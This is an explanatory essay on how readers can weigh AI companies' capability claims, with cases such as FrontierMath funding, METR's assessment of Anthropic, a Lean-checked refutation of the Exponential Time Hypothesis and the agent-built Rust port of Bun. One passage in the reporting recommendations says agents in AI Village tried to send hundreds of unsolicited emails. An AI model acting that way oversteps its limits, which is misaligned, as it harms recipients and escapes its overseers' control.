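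METR gave Epoch AI a grant for MirrorCode and helped build it. METR is funded mainly by donations and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though the companies have given it free access to models. Neither group sells a coding agent, but both depend on people caring about what AI can do, and benchmarks with striking results get more attention.

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, which some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement sooner, and admitted that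 it should have negotiated harder for openness. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to some of them.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, below the score OpenAI had reported. There were innocent explanations for the difference, since OpenAI had used another version of the model, probably with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. Epoch AI published the lower score despite having received money from OpenAI, so the funding evidently didn't stop it from reporting unfavorable results. The secrecy did the damage, because readers in December 2024 thought the test was independent and didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the questions and could see most of the answers.

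### Who grants access

Even testers who take no money from AI companies depend on them for access to their models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that several groups couldn't measure Claude Fable 5 properly after Anthropic released it in June 2026. Anthropic's safeguards screened each prompt for topics such as hacking and biology, and in Anthropic's own apps a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, so a tester who didn't check it could have mistaken Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's.

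The effect of refusals on scores depended on the subject. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures made little difference. On a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored about 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and about 56% without that help. On ProgramBench, every task set off the safeguards, perhaps because studying a sealed program in order to copy it resembles hacking, so any score would have been Opus 4.8's. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its official test because Anthropic insisted on keeping prompts for 30 days and the foundation didn't want its secret questions stored on someone else's computers.

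Anthropic had safety reasons for these rules, which made its model look worse in some tests, so they weren't meant to inflate its scores. But testers without a special arrangement couldn't check Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos 5, the stronger version without the same safeguards, because it wasn't on public sale. They also couldn't be sure that a result would hold for long, because Anthropic can change the safeguards at any time.

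### METR inside Anthropic

Outsiders can learn more if a company gives them access, but the company can set conditions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration*, published on November 5, 2026, is the most important example. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

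No public benchmark could have established this. A doubling is also the threshold pace named in Anthropic's safety policy, and five days after METR published, the company told investors that it had met that threshold. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration from the company's AI.

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so progress on other research may have been slower. Because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, readers can't redo the analysis or judge how far that evidence supports it. They have to rely on METR's judgement, although METR doesn't sell the product.

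The cuts are hard to explain as an attempt to improve Anthropic's image, because evidence of fast progress would have interested investors two weeks before the shares began trading, though it might also have alarmed regulators. A more worrying possibility is that evaluators become gentler over time because they want to be invited back. METR's criticism of the August report is evidence against this in METR's case. Still, a company can decline to renew an evaluator's access without giving a reason, and readers may never hear of evaluators who were not given access.

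### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

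The three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing the messages and the policies. A company that gives evaluators inside access has to protect some secrets, and an employee could break reasonable rules while trying to help. OpenAI may also have enforced its rules more strictly because the information was unwelcome. Even if OpenAI was entirely right, its remaining staff now have a reason to check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question, and some will decide it is safer not to answer.

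## How to weigh a demonstration, step by step

Evaluators can't test every product, and employees may not feel free to talk, so readers often see a company's claim before anyone has checked it. A reader with no inside access can still weigh it in five steps:

1. Split the announcement into separate claims.
2. For each claim, ask who could check it and whether anyone has.
3. Ask what the company supplied, how many attempts it made and what it has left out.
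4. Look for independent results on similar tasks.
5. Decide how far to change one's mind, and about which claim.

### One announcement, six claims

An announcement may claim that the artefact exists, that it works, that agents made it alone, that it cost a certain amount, that people would have taken a certain time to make it, and that the method will work elsewhere. Some of these claims are much easier to check than others, and one that anyone can confirm tends to make the rest look confirmed too. Someone who downloads a million lines of code may then believe that no human helped, which can't be established from the code alone.

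The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, writing in Asterisk in 2024, advised readers to look past a press release's headline to its details. He thought companies' headline claims often misled people, but their specific claims about benchmark scores were "almost always correct". The claims about Cursor's browser fit this pattern. Lin's report of more than a million lines of code was true, but the headline claim of a "working browser" was false for the code the public could download.

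Some claims can be checked in minutes. Willison needed only two commands on his own computer to test Sumner's claim that Claude Code already ran on the Rust version of Bun. Another programmer, Ajan Raj, then found a way to make Claude Code print the version of Bun inside it. If a claim is this easy to test and rivals would enjoy refuting it, several months without a refutation are good evidence that it is true. A few days is not long enough, since it took two days for anyone to report that Cursor's code didn't compile.

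The third step covers tests, oracles, specifications and expert labour, because anyone repeating the project will have to supply them too. The number of attempts matters because readers who see one success, without knowing it took 20 attempts, can learn almost nothing about how reliable the agents are. When something is missing, it helps to ask whether the company could easily have provided it and whether it had a good reason not to.

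Independent results are most useful when the tasks are about the same size as in the demonstration and the agents had similar tests and human help and the same access to the original code. Failures can go out of date, because a newer model may succeed at a task where an older one failed. An old success still shows that the task is possible.

How much a reader should revise their estimate depends on how much likelier the company would be to publish this evidence if the claim were true than if it were false. To use invented numbers, a reader might start with a 20% chance that agents can port a very large program. If a bare announcement is three times as likely when they can as when they can't, the chance rises to 43%. If outsiders are also running the ported program in their own products, the evidence might be 100 times as likely, which raises the chance to 96%. The same evidence barely affects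 the claim that people would have needed a year, because the company might well have written "a year" even if the true figure were six months.

### From machine-checked proofs to secret methods

Claims also differ in how much a reader has to trust the people making them. A machine-checked proof requires the least trust, and the best recent example concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem about variables that can each be true or false. Each condition in the problem lists three variables with a value for each, and is met if at least one of them has its listed value. Solving the problem means determining whether any choice of values meets all the conditions at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* variables, where *c* is some fixed number above zero. If *c* were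 0.1, every ten extra variables would double the minimum number of steps.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof that the hypothesis is false. The proof gives a method whose running time, ignoring less important factors, is 2 to the power of a constant times *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). As *n* grows, this exponent becomes smaller than *cn* for any fixed *c*, which is what the hypothesis ruled out. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The result of that check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or on the fact that OpenAI was trying to raise money at the time.

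A little trust is still necessary. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, explains that people can mistranslate a theorem into Lean, so that the computer checks a proof of something else. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien looked for such a mistake the day after the announcement and confirmed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the Lean statement expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

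Proofs from others soon made even this reliance on Lean less important. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists a separate paper from Anthropic and simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, all of which appeared within days. An elementary refutation followed a month later, and Cook (2026) describes it in *An elementary refutation of ETH* as simpler than the two companies' proofs.

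Even here, it helps to separate the claims. The theorem is true, but the method has no practical use. Szeider calculated that it amounts to trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions). The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store such a problem. The proof also can't show how anybody found it. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. That may well be true, but readers have to rely on Anthropic's account.

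Public code and products in daily use require readers to take somewhat more on trust. Anyone can run public code, but few people can judge a million lines of it, so most readers rely on experts to examine it and report what they find. For products in daily use, they rely on customers to notice faults and complain. Customers readily notice crashes but often miss security holes, so the two kinds of evidence are most useful together.

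A redacted report, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, comes next. Readers have to trust both the evaluator's judgement and the company's reasons for the redactions.

Readers have to take even more on trust when a company withholds its method. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, the two companies said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They had told the US government first, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

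Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Without this confirmation, the two companies would have been the only source, and a cautious reader could have suspended judgement. The agency has no AI model to sell, although it learned of the discovery from the US government rather than independently. Its confirmation makes the existence of the weaknesses at least as credible as METR's findings, but doesn't cover how much of the work the AI models did or how long an attack would take.

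The secrecy itself isn't suspicious, because publishing the methods would help attackers. The companies have also acted as if they believe their claim. Both brought forward their switch to newer encryption standards without these weaknesses to the first half of 2027.

Readers have to take estimates of what people would have done without AI on trust more than any other claim. Anthropic and OpenAI can check their own cryptographic results, but Sumner can't check how long a team would have taken to port Bun by hand, because no team tried.

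### Six recommendations for reporting

Companies could make all this easier for readers. Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for people who run long, realistic tests of agents. They found that almost every published test of this kind lacked a clear definition of what it measured, a record of human interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside capability. Their recommendations would have settled, or at least shortened, several arguments about past demonstrations:

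1. State what ability the test measures and what follows from a success. Enthusiasts compared Anthropic's compiler with what earlier agents could do, while critics compared it with a professional compiler, so they were answering different questions. Cursor could have listed in advance which libraries its agents might use and which pages the browser had to display. That would have avoided most of the dispute over "from scratch".
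2. Let people help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test, but record when, why and how they did so. With such a record, readers would know how often Carlini redesigned the compiler's tests. They could also judge borderline cases for themselves. Kapoor and colleagues blamed one crash in their iPhone experiment on the harness and not the agent, and pointed out that this was a judgement call.
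3. Study the agents' logs and publish them. Cursor's logs could have shown whether the browser had ever compiled before the announcement, and whether people had made any of the disputed commits. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so the people who ran the test will probably miss things that others would find.
4. Monitor the agents while they work, for example with a second agent that looks for anything odd. This mainly prevents harm. In AI Digest's AI Village, where several agents pursue open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. Cursor's automatic checks were already failing when it published the browser's code.
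5. Do a dry run first. Kapoor and colleagues did two before the iPhone experiment, and fixed several faults that could have spoiled the result. A dry run by a person might have revealed that one of ProgramBench's tasks came without usable documentation. A company should report its dry runs too, because a failed one that nobody hears about is a hidden attempt.
6. Report the cost. Cursor gave none for the browser, so customers couldn't tell whether they could afford a similar project. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest reporting the success rate for a given budget or number of attempts, which would reveal some of the failures.

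They followed their own advice and published some unflattering details about the iPhone experiment. Setup took about eight hours of human work, and the finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. They also warn that tests like theirs can't reliably rank models, because results can vary more between two runs of the same agent than between different agents.

A company could follow the recommendations and still run ten projects and report only the one that worked. Preventing this would require companies to announce each project before starting it.

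### The Bun port in five steps

Sumner makes most of the six claims in the last lines of his July post. He says that one engineer closely monitoring Claude Code took 11 days to get from nothing to a version of Bun that passed every test, and that a team of engineers would have needed a year.

Nobody disputes that the Rust version exists, and outsiders have confirmed some of the details. Sumner gives two commit counts, 6,778 in total and 6,502 without merges (commits that join one branch of the work to another). The difference is 276, exactly the number of merges that *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the public repository, found in the port.

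Evidence that the Rust version of Bun works comes from several sources. Prisma, which hosts other companies' programs on Bun, puts idle programs to sleep and wakes them when someone needs them. After a program woke, the old version of Bun still treated dead database connections as live, so new queries hung forever without an error. A Prisma engineer reported that the Rust version handled the same situation perfectly. This is better evidence than general praise because it describes a fault that others can try to reproduce.

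jarred and colleagues also report that Bun 1.4 passes 1,517 more of Node.js's own tests than version 1.3 did. The developers of a rival product wrote those tests, so Bun's team couldn't have made them easy. But the tests weren't held out, and much of the improvement probably came from ordinary work before or after the port.

Public code also let outsiders find faults. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, a critical blog post, says that the day after Sumner merged the port, somebody reported that the code had failed a check by Miri, a tool that looks for undefined behaviour in Rust programs (operations whose results the language doesn't guarantee). Anthropic's agents wrote a fix and reviewed it themselves. The report is a reason to expect more faults of this kind, but a program can fail such a check and still work for nearly all its users.

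Sumner directed the agents throughout and doesn't claim that they worked alone. Every branch in the outside analysis has a name beginning with "claude", which suggests that agents wrote nearly all the code.

Readers can partly check the cost because Sumner published the token counts. The agents read 5.9 billion tokens at full price and another 72 billion at the discount for text the model has recently processed, and they wrote 690 million. At $10, $1 and $50 per million tokens respectively, the total is $165,500, close to the $165,000 he reports. Those prices are in the same ratio as Anthropic's prices for earlier models. The arithmetic is therefore plausible, though only Anthropic can confirm the token counts.

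For the third step, Sumner supplied a huge test suite, the old source code and his own expertise. The public history shows one attempt. The main omissions are the hours he worked, the later costs and the compilation speed.

No independent test closely resembles the port, though MirrorCode comes nearest. Its agents succeeded with less help, which makes Sumner's result more believable, but they did so only on much smaller programs.

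| Claim | Best check so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Rust version exists | Anyone can download it | Certain |
| It works | Prisma and Trigger.dev use it, and Claude Code depends on it | True for ordinary use, with some bugs and an unknown number of security holes |
| Agents did it alone | Sumner's own account | False, and not what he claimed. Agents wrote the code under an expert's close direction |
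| It cost $165,000 | The sum is consistent with the published token counts | Probably right for model use before the merge, but well below the full cost |
| Three engineers would have needed a year | None | Many months of skilled work is likely. The exact figure deserves little weight |
| It will work elsewhere | The same team has ported a second program | Likely for programs with equally good tests and an equally expert engineer. Otherwise unknown |

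A reader who doubted in April 2026 that agents could port a program of this size should now be almost sure that they can, at least with help like Sumner's. The same reader should be only a little more confident that agents could port a bank's 30-year-old payment system that has few tests and whose programmers have retired. A successful port of such a system by a company that doesn't sell AI would be much stronger evidence of that than another port by Bun's team.

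### Rejecting a true claim

These steps also protect against dismissing a claim because its source profits from it. To check for this bias, a reader can imagine that a university with nothing to sell had published the same evidence. That would not change the credibility of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis or the existence of Bun's Rust version, but it would make the estimate of a year somewhat more believable. The estimate would still be weak evidence, because it is a guess about work that nobody did.

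Piirainen's post against the port combined facts anyone could check, such as the missed release dates, with a suspicion that Sumner and Anthropic had chosen Rust early and used Bun's memory bugs as an excuse to show off Claude.

His facts were a good reason to doubt the team's schedule and worry about maintenance, but they had little bearing on whether the program worked, and neither did his theory about motives. Prisma's database connections would still have recovered if Anthropic had wanted only publicity. A reader who took his post as a verdict on the whole project would have mistakenly treated six claims as one.

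Readers can apply the same steps to critics' claims. Anyone can time a build to test Kelley's hint that Bun now compiles slowly, but outsiders can't check his account of what Bun's team told him about fuzzing.

A claim can be true even when the evidence for it is poor. In Chan's example, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024 and compared its scores with those of the original GPT-4, which was a year old. OpenAI's newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. But after using the models himself, Chan still thought Claude 3 was slightly better. A reader who discovers that a comparison is unfair should usually go back to what they believed before they saw it. The unfair comparison counts against the claim only if the company would probably have had better evidence to show had the claim been true.

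Sometimes it makes sense to act on a claim before the evidence is conclusive. A bank's head of security might think the weaknesses found by Anthropic and OpenAI have only a modest chance of ever affecting the bank. If they never do, switching early to the newer encryption standards brings forward some spending that the bank would probably have to make anyway. If they do, and the bank has ignored the warning because AI companies like publicity, attackers could read its customers' data. On December 2, before the methods were public, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch.
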